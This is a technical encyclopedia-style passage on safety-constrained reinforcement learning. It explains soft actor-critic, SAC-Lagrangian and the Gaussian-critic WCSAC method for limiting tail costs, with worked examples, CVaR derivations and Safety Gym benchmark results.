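# Worst-case and feasibility-preserving soft actor-critic methods for safety-constrained reinforcement learning

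## Soft actor-critic with a safety budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Safety-constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and limits how much of it the agent may incur. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a 2018 algorithm from UC Berkeley and Google Brain for robots and other systems with continuous controls. Since 2020, researchers have developed safety-constrained versions of it. The simplest keeps the average cost within the limit. Later versions apply the limit to the highest-cost outcomes, or to every state from which the agent can still stay safe.

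### Rewards, costs and the constrained problem

For example, suppose a small wheeled robot must reach a target on a floor with some dangerous patches. At each time step the robot observes a state s through its sensors and applies an action a, here the forces on its wheels. The policy π is the rule for choosing actions. In SAC the choice is random, and π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) measures progress on the task, and the cost c(s, a) measures harm, for instance 1 for a step inside a dangerous patch and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, often after a fixed number of steps.

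The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, and the cost return is the sum of costs. Most algorithms use discounted sums, which multiply a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of a cost now, and a cost 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Discounting is convenient because it allows one value function to be used at every time step, but the limits people care about usually give equal weight to harm throughout an episode.

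On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), update the policy with data that the current policy has just produced and then discard that data. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, attribute much of reinforcement learning's need for data to this practice. Off-policy algorithms, including SAC, store every transition (the state, action, reward, cost and next state) in a replay buffer and reuse it. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, prefer off-policy methods because fewer samples can mean fewer unsafe interactions. However, any average over the buffer includes states that the current policy no longer visits.

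The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard mathematical form of the problem. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state, a reward function, a cost function and a budget d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The aim is to find the policy that solves

max E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)]  subject to  E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

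where E is the average over episodes and the sums may be discounted or not.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to subtracting a weighted cost from the reward because nobody can work out before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A budget also marks a natural point below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Critics of the constrained approach reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it still produces an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues concede that cost functions need specifying, but point out that they can be learned from human data, just as reward functions can. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a person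 would transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

### How soft actor-critic learns

SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[Σ r(s_t, a_t) + β H(π(·|s_t))].

H is the entropy of the policy in a given state, the average of −log π(a|s). It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The entropy temperature β sets the weight of the entropy bonus, and as β goes to zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. Haarnoja and colleagues write the temperature as α, but the safety literature uses α for something else. The bonus makes the agent explore more widely and leads the policy to give equal probability to actions that look equally good.

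Two kinds of network do the learning. The critic estimates the soft Q-function, Q_r(s, a): the discounted reward to come, including future entropy bonuses, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Its training rests on a consistency condition, that the value now must equal the reward now plus the discounted value one step later. For each transition in a batch from the replay buffer, SAC therefore computes a target

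y = r + γ[Q_r(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′)],

where s′ is the stored next state and a′ is a new action sampled from the current policy. A gradient step then shrinks the squared gap between Q_r(s, a) and y. Because a′ comes from the current policy and not from the buffer, old transitions remain usable after the policy has changed.

Two additions stabilise this step. The first is a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights are a slow moving average of the critic's weights. SAC uses it to compute y because y would otherwise contain the critic's own output, and every update would also shift the target. The second is a twin critic. Policy updates favour actions with high predicted values, including some that are high only by mistake, which pushes the estimates upward over time. SAC therefore trains two critics independently and uses the smaller prediction. Haarnoja and colleagues could train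 even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but two critics sped up training significantly. Implementations vary, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives pseudocode that averages the critics when updating the policy.

The actor is the network that represents the policy, typically by giving the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over actions. It minimises

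E[β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a)],

with states from the buffer and actions from the current policy. If the policy could take any shape, the minimum would lie at π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q_r(s, a)/β), so better actions get exponentially more probability and β determines how sharply. To obtain a gradient, SAC writes each action as a function of the state and a random noise sample. The slope of the critic with respect to the action then feeds straight into the policy's weights.

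That leaves β. A good value depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues removed the need to choose it by hand. They required the policy's average entropy to stay above a minimum H₀ and treated β as the Lagrange multiplier of that requirement, meaning a weight that rises while the requirement fails and falls while it holds. The loss for β is

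J(β) = E[−β(log π(a|s) + H₀)].

A common choice for H₀ is minus the number of action dimensions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) uses −18 for an underwater vehicle controller with 18 outputs. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37, which is a modest amount of randomness for a control that runs from −1 to 1.

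The convergence proof for the underlying iteration assumes a finite set of actions and exact updates. The alternating update of policy and multiplier converges under convexity assumptions that neural networks violate, and Haarnoja and colleagues say only that it works in practice. They used it to train a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, which learned to walk in about two hours and 160,000 steps. However, people had to reset the robot whenever it fell or drifted off, and efforts to eliminate those resets led to the first safety-constrained version of SAC.

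### Adding a safety critic and a multiplier

The kind of multiplier that keeps entropy above a minimum can also keep a measure of danger below a maximum. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used both multipliers at once on the Minitaur robot. Falls could damage the robot's motors, and each recovery took more than 12 seconds, longer than a walking episode. The safety constraint limited the torso's tilt at each time step to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll. A second critic learned to predict the safety term, and a multiplier set the weight of that prediction relative to the reward.

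On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human help and the third needed two manual resets. This was due in large part to a separate scheduler, which alternated between walking forward and backward to keep the robot inside its training area. Simulations isolate the effect of the constraint better. Over five random seeds, the constrained version learned to walk with about 40 falls, against more than 100 for SAC without a safety term. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1.0, the best of those tested, produced fewer falls than the multiplier did. The multiplier's advantage was that it removed the search for a penalty weight, which on a physical robot could require a full training run per candidate.

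Tilt at each step is a local constraint. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, carried the method over to the cost return of a whole trajectory, and this is the form that people now usually mean by SAC-Lagrangian. It adds two parts to SAC. The safety critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the expected discounted cost return after action a in state s, and it trains like the reward critic, with the target c + γQ_c(s′, a′) and no entropy term. The Lagrange multiplier κ, which cannot fall below zero, is the price of cost in units of reward. The actor's loss gains one term:

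J(π) = E[β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + κQ_c(s, a)].

The multiplier has a loss of its own:

J(κ) = E[κ(d − Q_c(s, a))].

The slope of this second loss with respect to κ is d − Q_c. Suppose the safety critic predicts a discounted cost return of 3.0, the discounted budget is 2.5 and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent changes κ by −0.1 × (2.5 − 3.0), an increase of 0.05. If the critic had predicted 2.0, κ would have decreased by 0.05.

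A state with two options shows how such a change affects behaviour. A short cut has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 3.0, and a detour has a predicted reward of 9 and a predicted cost of 1.5. At κ = 0.60, the short cut scores 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 and the detour 9 − 0.9 = 8.1. Two increases of 0.05 bring κ to 0.70, and the scores become 7.9 and 7.95. Because the policy is random, its choices shift gradually. With β = 0.1, the ideal odds move from about 2.7 to 1 for the short cut to about 1.6 to 1 for the detour. As long as the predicted cost stays over budget, κ keeps rising and the odds keep shifting towards the detour.

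Implementations differ slightly from this arithmetic. Yang and colleagues (2022) keep κ positive by writing it as log(1 + exp(x)) and applying the gradient steps to x, which makes the steps in κ smaller when κ is small. They also give κ a larger learning rate than the other parts, because a multiplier that adapts slowly leaves the policy unsafe for longer. They train two reward critics but only one network for the expected cost. Taking the smaller of two predictions, as is done for reward, would be wrong for cost, because underestimating cost is the dangerous error.

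### From an episode budget to a discounted one

The safety critic predicts a discounted cost return, but people state budgets as undiscounted totals per episode. Comparing the critic's output directly with an episode budget of 25 would make the constraint far too loose. Yang and colleagues convert the budget by assuming that the agent incurs the same cost at every step. A budget d over at most T_max steps then allows d/T_max per step, and the discounted sum of that amount over T steps is

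d(1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ)T_max).

For d = 25, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the allowance is 0.025 per step. Its discounted sum over an episode is almost exactly 100 times that, so the discounted budget is about 2.5.

In practice, costs are spread unevenly over time. A robot that crosses a dangerous patch incurs cost for several steps in a row and then none for a long time. Suppose an episode has 25 unsafe steps, which exactly meets the budget. If they are the first 25 steps, the discounted cost return from the start is about 22, but if they begin at step 500, it is about 0.15. The first episode would violate a constraint checked only at the starting state and the second would satisfy it, although their undiscounted costs are equal.

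The conversion works in practice because SAC-Lagrangian, as Yang and colleagues set it out in 2021, updates κ with states from the replay buffer and not only with starting states. The predicted cost of the burst at step 500 averages about 2.5 over the episode's 1,000 states, because it is substantial in roughly a hundred states before the burst. For the burst at the very start, the average is only 0.3, since hardly any states precede it. Yang and colleagues note that agents often incur no cost early in an episode, which favours this method. The CMDP limits cost from the starting states, but they consider the substitution valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long. It also worked in their experiments outside those conditions. Because it remains an approximation, the measured, undiscounted cost per episode is the figure to trust in a published result.

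### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most published results for these methods come from two related sets of simulated robot tasks. The first, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it moves a box onto a target.

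The agent should avoid several things on the floor. Hazards are circles that it can enter, but at a cost. Vases are fragile objects, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button tasks, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe. The agent has no map and senses nearby objects through a simulated lidar, which reports how close they are in each direction. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so the undiscounted cost return of an episode is its number of unsafe steps. The difficulty levels run from 0, with no unsafe elements, to 2, with many. For example, PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path, and the cost return varies between episodes even for a fixed policy.

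Ray and colleagues let the user choose the budget. The usual value is now 25, which allows 2.5 percent of the steps in a 1,000-step episode to be unsafe. This limit is useful for comparing algorithms but would be unacceptable for a robot working among people.

How demanding 25 is depends heavily on the task. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, applied it to every algorithm they tested, and their runs of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, show how far an unconstrained agent overshoots:

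| Task | Mean episode cost of unconstrained PPO | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 48 | 1.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 59 | 2.4 |
| CarButton1 | 399 | 16 |
| Humanoid velocity | 960 | 38 |

Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym, whose link to its physics engine lost support after 2021. It keeps Safety Gym's three robots and adds a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and new tasks, including velocity tasks that reward fast movement but impose a speed limit. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating, so scores on tasks with the same name in the two suites are not strictly comparable. Newer suites, such as *CRAX* (2026), aim for faster testing.

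Neither of the original benchmark papers reports results for any version of SAC. Ray and colleagues tested PPO, TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and constrained policy optimization, and Ji and colleagues covered a larger set of algorithms. Evidence on SAC-Lagrangian therefore comes mainly from papers that use it as a baseline for a newer method, and authors have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

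In a 2022 article, Yang and colleagues ran SAC-Lagrangian as a special case of their own algorithm, with 10 random seeds and 1,000 test episodes per task. On a simple map with one hazard and a budget of 8, it finished at a mean undiscounted cost of 8.04. It did worse on PointGoal1, averaging 40.4 against a budget of 25, though plain SAC averaged 62.8. On CarButton1, the constraint reduced the cost from 201 to 65, still more than twice the budget. The multiplier κ should have kept rising in both cases, but it soon settled at a small value. Yang and colleagues suspect that the safety critic's prediction had dropped below the budget while the true cost had not. The loss for κ would not correct this error because it depends only on the predicted cost.

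### Four meanings of "worst case"

Even when SAC-Lagrangian works as intended, it limits only the average cost, so it can allow rare episodes with very high cost. Suppose a robot's undiscounted cost is 0 in 95 percent of episodes and 200 in the other 5 percent. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. Whether the robot is also safe "in the worst case" depends on which of four definitions of the phrase is used.

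The safety budget may apply to the costly tail of outcomes, usually measured by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the worst tenth of this robot's episodes, half cost 200 and half cost nothing, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, which exceeds the budget.

"Worst case" may also refer to the worst state. A statewise constraint must hold from each state, regardless of the average over states. If the 5 percent risk is the same from every starting position, the expected cost is 10 everywhere and the robot meets the constraint. But if one starting position in twenty always leads to a cost of 200 and the others to none, the robot fails from that position, even though the distribution of costs over all episodes is the same. There may be no policy that would keep the robot safe from there, a problem that does not arise with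 tail measures.

In a third reading, the worst case is the worst plausible model of the environment. The 5 percent might come from a simulator, and on a real floor with less grip the figure might be 15 percent, which would raise the mean cost to 30. A policy robust in this sense has to stay within budget under every model in some plausible set. Knowing the full distribution of costs under one model does not help with this. Yang and colleagues also distinguish randomness in outcomes, which their method handles, from uncertainty about how the environment works, which they leave to future work.

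The strictest reading of the budget requires each episode to stay within it with probability one. Ray and colleagues mention a looser requirement, the chance constraint, which caps the probability that the cost exceeds some level. Setting that cap to zero gives the strict version. The example robot violates the strict limit because one in twenty of its episodes has a cost of 200.

The safety-constrained versions of SAC mostly address the high-cost tail of the distribution of episodes and the worst state. Despite its name, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses the tail. It limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, so single episodes within that fraction can still far exceed the budget.

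## Constraining the most costly outcomes with a Gaussian cost critic

SAC-Lagrangian constrains the expected cost, while WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes. WCSAC's safety critic must therefore learn both the mean and the spread of the cost return. The original version assumes that the cost return follows a Gaussian distribution, so the average over the worst outcomes has a simple formula.

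### A budget met on average and exceeded most of the time

Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a problem that has two states and two time steps. At each step the agent either moves, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or stays put, with no reward or cost. The undiscounted cost budget is 1.95, so moving twice exceeds it.

The Lagrangian method's policy is assumed to move with a probability of about 0.9 in each state. The agent's expected cost is then 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it moves at the first step and 0.9 if it stays, both within the budget. But the agent has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of moving twice, which exceeds the budget.

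A better optimiser makes this worse. Reward and cost are equal here, so the highest expected return from the start is the budget, 1.95. The agent can reach it by always moving at the first step and moving at the second with probability 0.95, but it then exceeds the budget in 95 percent of episodes.

Now suppose that the budget applies to the CVaR at α = 0.1, so that the worst tenth of episodes must average at most 1.95. Let q be the probability of moving twice, and let the agent move exactly once in all other episodes. If q is below 0.1, the worst tenth consists of a share q with cost 2 and a share 0.1 − q with cost 1, and its average is

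[2q + (0.1 − q)] / 0.1 = 1 + 10q.

This reaches 1.95 at q = 0.095. The best policy therefore always moves once and moves a second time with probability 0.095, for an expected return of 1.095. This return is 44 percent lower than under the average constraint, and the share of episodes over budget falls from 95 percent to 9.5 percent.

Under a tail constraint, it also matters at which steps the agent acts randomly. If it had to move with the same probability at both steps, that probability could be at most 0.31 (the square root of 0.095), and the expected return would be only 0.62. This doesn't matter under the average constraint, where moving with probability 0.975 at both steps also yields 1.95. SAC rewards randomness at every step, which is a disadvantage here. Yang and colleagues advise setting the minimum entropy H₀ low, or dropping it, when safety is critical.

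### Conditional value at risk

Let C be the cost return and F its cumulative distribution function. The value at risk is the quantile F⁻¹(1 − α), which for α = 0.1 is the 90th percentile. CVaR is the average of everything from that point up:

CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)].

At α = 1, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) equals the mean cost, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the largest possible cost. The finance literature often uses the opposite convention, in which 0.9 denotes the worst tenth of outcomes.

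The value at risk would be a poor safety measure because it ignores how large the costs in the tail are. For the robot with a 5 percent chance of a cost of 200, the 90th percentile is 0, although the CVaR is 100. A policy whose CVaR is within the budget d also exceeds the budget in less than a fraction α of its episodes. If a fraction α or more exceeded d, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of such episodes, and their average, the CVaR, would exceed d too.

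The formula above is exact only for continuous distributions. In the best policy for the two-step problem, 90.5 percent of episodes cost exactly 1, so the 90th percentile is 1 and every episode lies at or above it. The formula then returns the overall mean, 1.095, when the worst tenth actually averages 1.95. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give a version that holds for any distribution:

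CVaR_α(C) = min over g of { g + E[max(C − g, 0)] / α }.

In the example, the expression is smallest at g = 1, where it equals 1 + 0.095/0.1 = 1.95. The distinction matters for anyone who measures safety by counting unsafe steps, because counts are whole numbers and many episodes tie at zero. Sorting the test episodes by cost and averaging the worst tenth gives the correct value.

### The Gaussian formula

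For a Gaussian cost return, CVaR depends only on the mean and the standard deviation. Write C = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. The worst fraction α of outcomes has Z above z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), so

CVaR_α(C) = μ + σ E[Z | Z ≥ z] = μ + (σ/α) ∫_z^∞ xφ(x) dx.

The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral is simply φ(z). Because φ is symmetric, φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) equals φ(Φ⁻¹(α)). With the critic's mean Q_c and variance V_c in place of μ and σ², this becomes the safety measure of WCSAC:

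Γ(s, a, α) = Q_c(s, a) + α⁻¹φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) √V_c(s, a).

So the risk level only sets how many standard deviations to add to the mean. For a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5:

| Risk level α | Standard deviations added | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 18.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 23.3 |

At α = 0.9, the measure is close to the plain average. Even at α = 0.01, it is below the worst case, which is infinite for a Gaussian. Real cost returns can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the formula can underestimate CVaR. For the robot with a 5 percent chance of a cost of 200, the formula gives 86.5 at α = 0.1, but the true CVaR is 100.

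### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), a paper from Apple on simulated driving, introduced the use of this closed form in an actor-critic algorithm. The algorithm needs a CVaR for every state and action in each training batch, and estimating each one by sampling whole trajectories would be far too slow. Instead, its critic outputs a mean and a variance, from which the closed form gives the CVaR directly.

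Their method subtracts 50 from the reward for a collision instead of using a separate cost and budget. The policy maximises the CVaR of the return, taken over the lower tail. They first tried larger collision penalties, such as −1,000, but the resulting policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre. A single network takes α as an input, so a user can change how cautious the car is after training.

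On an unprotected left turn, policies with α of 0.3 or below had no collisions in 100 trials, even when traffic was faster and denser than in training. At α = 1, the collision rate was 15 percent under training conditions and up to 26 percent under altered conditions. On highway merges, caution lowered the completion rate when traffic changed. At α = 0.02, the car completed every merge under training conditions but at most 7 percent in changed traffic, where it almost never collided. DDPG, an ordinary off-policy algorithm that maximises average return, completed at least 95 percent of those merges, with collision rates of 1 to 5 percent.

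DDPG also had no collisions on the left turn under training conditions, while the α = 1 policy had a 15 percent collision rate. Both aim to maximise average return, so the α = 1 policy was a weak risk-neutral baseline, and comparing low-α policies with it probably overstates the benefit of risk aversion.

The paper has two technical flaws. First, it gives the coefficient as φ(α)/Φ(α), which is 0.74 instead of 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 0.29 instead of zero at α = 1. The expression is correct only if its argument is the α-quantile of the standard normal, not α. Yang and colleagues give the correct form. Second, in the theorem that justifies the policy gradient, Tang and colleagues assume a deterministic policy and deterministic transitions. Under those assumptions, the return from a given state and action has no variance, and CVaR equals the mean at every α. The theorem covers only the case without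 risk, so their support for the method in risky settings is experimental.

### Learning the variance

The mean critic Q_c trains exactly as in SAC-Lagrangian. The variance needs a recursion of its own, which Yang and colleagues also take from Tang and colleagues. Write the discounted cost return as C = c + γC′, where C′ is the cost return from the next state and action. The variance is E[C²] − Q_c², and expanding the square gives

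V_c(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q_c′] + γ² E[V_c′] + γ² E[(Q_c′)²] − Q_c(s, a)².

Primes mark the critics' values at the next state s′ and next action a′, and the averages run over both. The expression becomes much simpler after substituting Q_c = c + γE[Q_c′]. Its square is c² + 2γc E[Q_c′] + γ²(E[Q_c′])², so the terms in c cancel and what remains is

V_c(s, a) = γ²(E[V_c′] + Var[Q_c′]).

The variance now comes from the variance that will remain after the next step and the spread in expected cost across the situations that step may lead to. The immediate cost adds none because the state and action determine it. Suppose the next step has no cost and is equally likely to lead to a situation with an expected cost of 2 or 6, each with a variance of 1. Then Var[Q_c′] is 4, and at γ = 0.99 the total variance is 0.99² × (1 + 4) = 4.9, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2.

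The algorithm trains with the long form because the replay buffer holds only one next state for each stored transition, and the short form's Var[Q_c′] cannot be computed from a single sample. The long form avoids this by subtracting the square of the critic's own estimate, Q_c(s, a), which already reflects many transitions. In the example, Q_c is 3.96. A transition to the low-cost situation gives a variance target of −10.8 and one to the high-cost situation gives 20.6, which average to the correct value of 4.9. However, a variance cannot be negative, and the next step takes a square root, so any implementation has to clip negative targets.

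To compare the predicted distribution with its target, WCSAC uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to shift to turn one distribution into another. For two Gaussians the squared distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

This splits into a loss for each critic, where a bar marks the target:

J(Q_c) = E[(Q̄_c − Q_c)²],

J(V_c) = E[V̄_c + V_c − 2√(V̄_c V_c)].

The loss for Q_c is the squared error, and the loss for V_c is the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations. The V_c loss compares standard deviations one transition at a time, so the critic learns the average of the targets' square roots, which is lower than the square root of their average. Cutting off negative targets, however, raises the estimate. In the example, the two errors nearly cancel (the critic would learn a standard deviation of 2.27, and the true value is 2.21),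 but there is no reason to expect this in general.

Yang and colleagues use separate networks for the mean and the variance. Each can be smaller than a joint network, so the total number of parameters doesn't have to grow. With this split, removing the variance network from WCSAC leaves SAC-Lagrangian, which makes it a clean baseline.

### The full training loop

The rest of the algorithm is SAC-Lagrangian with Γ in place of Q_c. The actor minimises

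J(π) = E[β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + κΓ(s, a, α)],

and the multiplier minimises

J(κ) = E[κ(d − Γ(s, a, α))],

where d is the discounted budget. Suppose that this budget is 1.5 and that the critics predict a mean discounted cost return of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. SAC-Lagrangian compares 1.2 with 1.5 and lowers κ. At α = 0.9, Γ is 1.28 and κ also falls. At α = 0.1, Γ is 1.90 and κ rises. The actor can then respond by lowering the mean or by choosing actions with more predictable costs. At α = 0.1, reducing the standard deviation by one unit is worth as much as reducing the mean by 1.755.

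Training alternates between collecting data and updating the networks:

1. The agent samples an action from the current policy, applies it, and stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch from the buffer and computes Γ for it.
3. It updates the two reward critics as in ordinary SAC.
4. It updates the mean critic and the variance critic with the two losses above.
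5. It updates the actor, then the entropy temperature β, then the multiplier κ.
6. It moves the four target networks (two for reward, one each for the mean and variance of cost) a small way towards the current networks.

The only computation added to SAC-Lagrangian is the variance network and its target copy.

### The 2021 StaticEnv experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on two navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. In StaticEnv, the Point robot starts from a random position and has to reach a fixed goal near one fixed hazard. Each step inside the hazard incurs a cost of 1. The reward is the progress towards the goal plus a bonus for arriving, minus 0.2 per step to encourage speed. The undiscounted cost budget was 15 per episode of at most 1,000 steps, or about 1.5 after the conversion to a discounted budget described earlier.

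Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm for 3 million steps with each of three random seeds. They then ran each final policy 100 times and estimated CVaR by averaging the worst 300α of the algorithm's 300 test runs. All costs and returns in the table are undiscounted. CPO is constrained policy optimization, an on-policy method.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Mean return |
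|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |
| Random policy | 49.1 | 54.5 | 98.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its constraint with a mean cost of 14.3, but about 99 percent of the total cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Those 30 episodes averaged 141.8 unsafe steps, while the other 270 averaged roughly 0.1. Plain SAC, which ignores cost, averaged only 56.5 in its worst tenth because it takes the shortest path and routinely crosses the hazard. Constraining the average cost therefore reduced the mean by a third but made the worst-tenth average two and a half times as high. However, with only three seeds,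 a single bad training run could have produced all 30 of the worst episodes, and the published figures do not separate the seeds.

WCSAC at α = 0.1 was the only algorithm to keep its CVaR at that level within the budget of 15, and it did so narrowly, at 14.3. Another 21 unsafe steps across the 30 worst episodes would have raised the CVaR to 15. Its mean return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.97 for SAC. The gap to SAC equals the time penalty for seven extra steps at 0.2 each, which is a modest detour. Plots of the robot's paths are consistent with such a detour, since the α = 0.1 policy keeps away from the hazard, while SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC at α = 0.9 still cut through it when that saves time.

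The α = 0.9 result is harder to interpret. Its mean cost was less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's, and its return was twice as high. Eliminating long stays in the hazard improves both, because a robot that lingers there loses reward as well as incurring cost. But a nearly neutral criterion gives little reason to eliminate them. For costs that are never negative, CVaR at α = 0.9 is at most the mean divided by 0.9, so any policy with a mean of 13.5 or less satisfies a budget of 15. The Gaussian formula is stricter when the distribution is very uneven. If rare episodes cost about 142 and all others nothing, it would require a mean of about 8.4, which is still twice the measured 4.2.

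Something other than the risk level must therefore account for part of the difference, most likely chance variation between training runs. In a ten-seed test that Yang and colleagues published in 2022, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 8.04 against a budget of 8, which supports this explanation. The test used StaticEnv without the time penalty. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 13.4 at α = 0.5 and a return of 0.75, while WCSAC at α = 0.5 had a mean cost of 6.16, a CVaR of 7.30 and a return of 0.66. As expected, the tail constraint reduced CVaR with a small loss of return.

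The surprising result influenced later comparisons. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reused StaticEnv and ran WCSAC at α = 0.9 because that setting had supposedly done best on both reward and cost. It beat SAC-Lagrangian on both but had the highest cost of the three WCSAC settings. A comparison at α = 0.9 is also weak evidence of how well WCSAC controls tail costs.

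In the second task, DynamicEnv, the goal and several hazards change position in every episode. All the safety-constrained methods except CPO settled within the budget on average, and lower risk levels led to fewer unsafe steps during training. Yang and colleagues published only training curves for this task, not tail costs, so the 2021 evidence on tails comes from one map with one hazard.

### What the constraint covers

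The aim is to limit the total cost of the worst episodes, but WCSAC constrains Γ, which describes discounted cost from a given state onwards. Γ excludes cost the agent has already incurred, so in effect the budget resets at every step. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ stays within the budget at every state and action the policy visits, but a single multiplier can only enforce this on average over the replay buffer.

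The two-step problem shows how much the average CVaR over replayed states can differ from the CVaR at the start of an episode. If the agent always moves, the CVaR of its remaining cost is 2 at the first step and 1 at the second. The average is 1.5, below the budget of 1.95, so κ would fall to zero and the agent would keep exceeding the budget in every episode. This is an extreme case, with neither the strong discounting nor the long episodes that justify using replayed states. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the approximation is much better, though still not exact.

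Another problem, which long episodes do not fix, is that the critic's variance covers only the uncertainty that remains given the current state. The robot in the earlier example always incurs a cost of 200 from one starting position in twenty and none from the others. The outcome from each position is certain, so V_c is zero and, ignoring discounting, Γ equals the expected cost however low α is set. Averaged over starting positions, Γ is only 10, while the CVaR of whole episodes at α = 0.1 is 100. Safety Gym tasks with random layouts partly share this problem, since the layout may largely determine how dangerous an episode will be.

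*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), a study of human decisions, describes another problem with keeping α the same at every step: an agent that applies CVaR this way to all its future outcomes can prefer one plan at the start and a different one a step later. To follow the original plan, it would have to adjust α as events unfold, in one example from 0.1 at the first stage to 1.0 at the second. WCSAC does not adjust α, which is a practical compromise. Constraining the tail of the whole episode exactly would be considerably harder, since the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. One popular remedy adds the current risk level to the state and trains a single policy for all levels, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) concludes that this approach is structurally flawed.

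For these reasons, a low Γ during training is weak evidence that the tail is safe. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluated the Gaussian version on complete test episodes and found it tail-safe on every seed in only two of four simulated locomotion tasks.

WCSAC also lacks a convergence proof, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They cite SAC's guarantee that each ideal policy update improves the policy, but the proof of that guarantee expands a policy's value one step at a time as a sum of expectations. CVaR with a fixed α cannot be expanded this way, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to WCSAC.

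The method also does not guarantee safety during training. The cost critic starts with no information about the hazard and learns only from the costs that the robot incurs. Early in training on the simulated StaticEnv, the robot sometimes entered the hazard and could not get out. On a physical robot, each such episode could cause damage, whatever the risk level of the final policy.

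## Learning the full distribution of costs

The Gaussian critic in WCSAC estimates the mean and standard deviation of the cost return, and a formula uses them to calculate the tail. In 2022, Yang and colleagues added a second version whose critic learns the whole distribution, so the tail estimate no longer depends on an assumed shape.

### How wrong the Gaussian estimate can be

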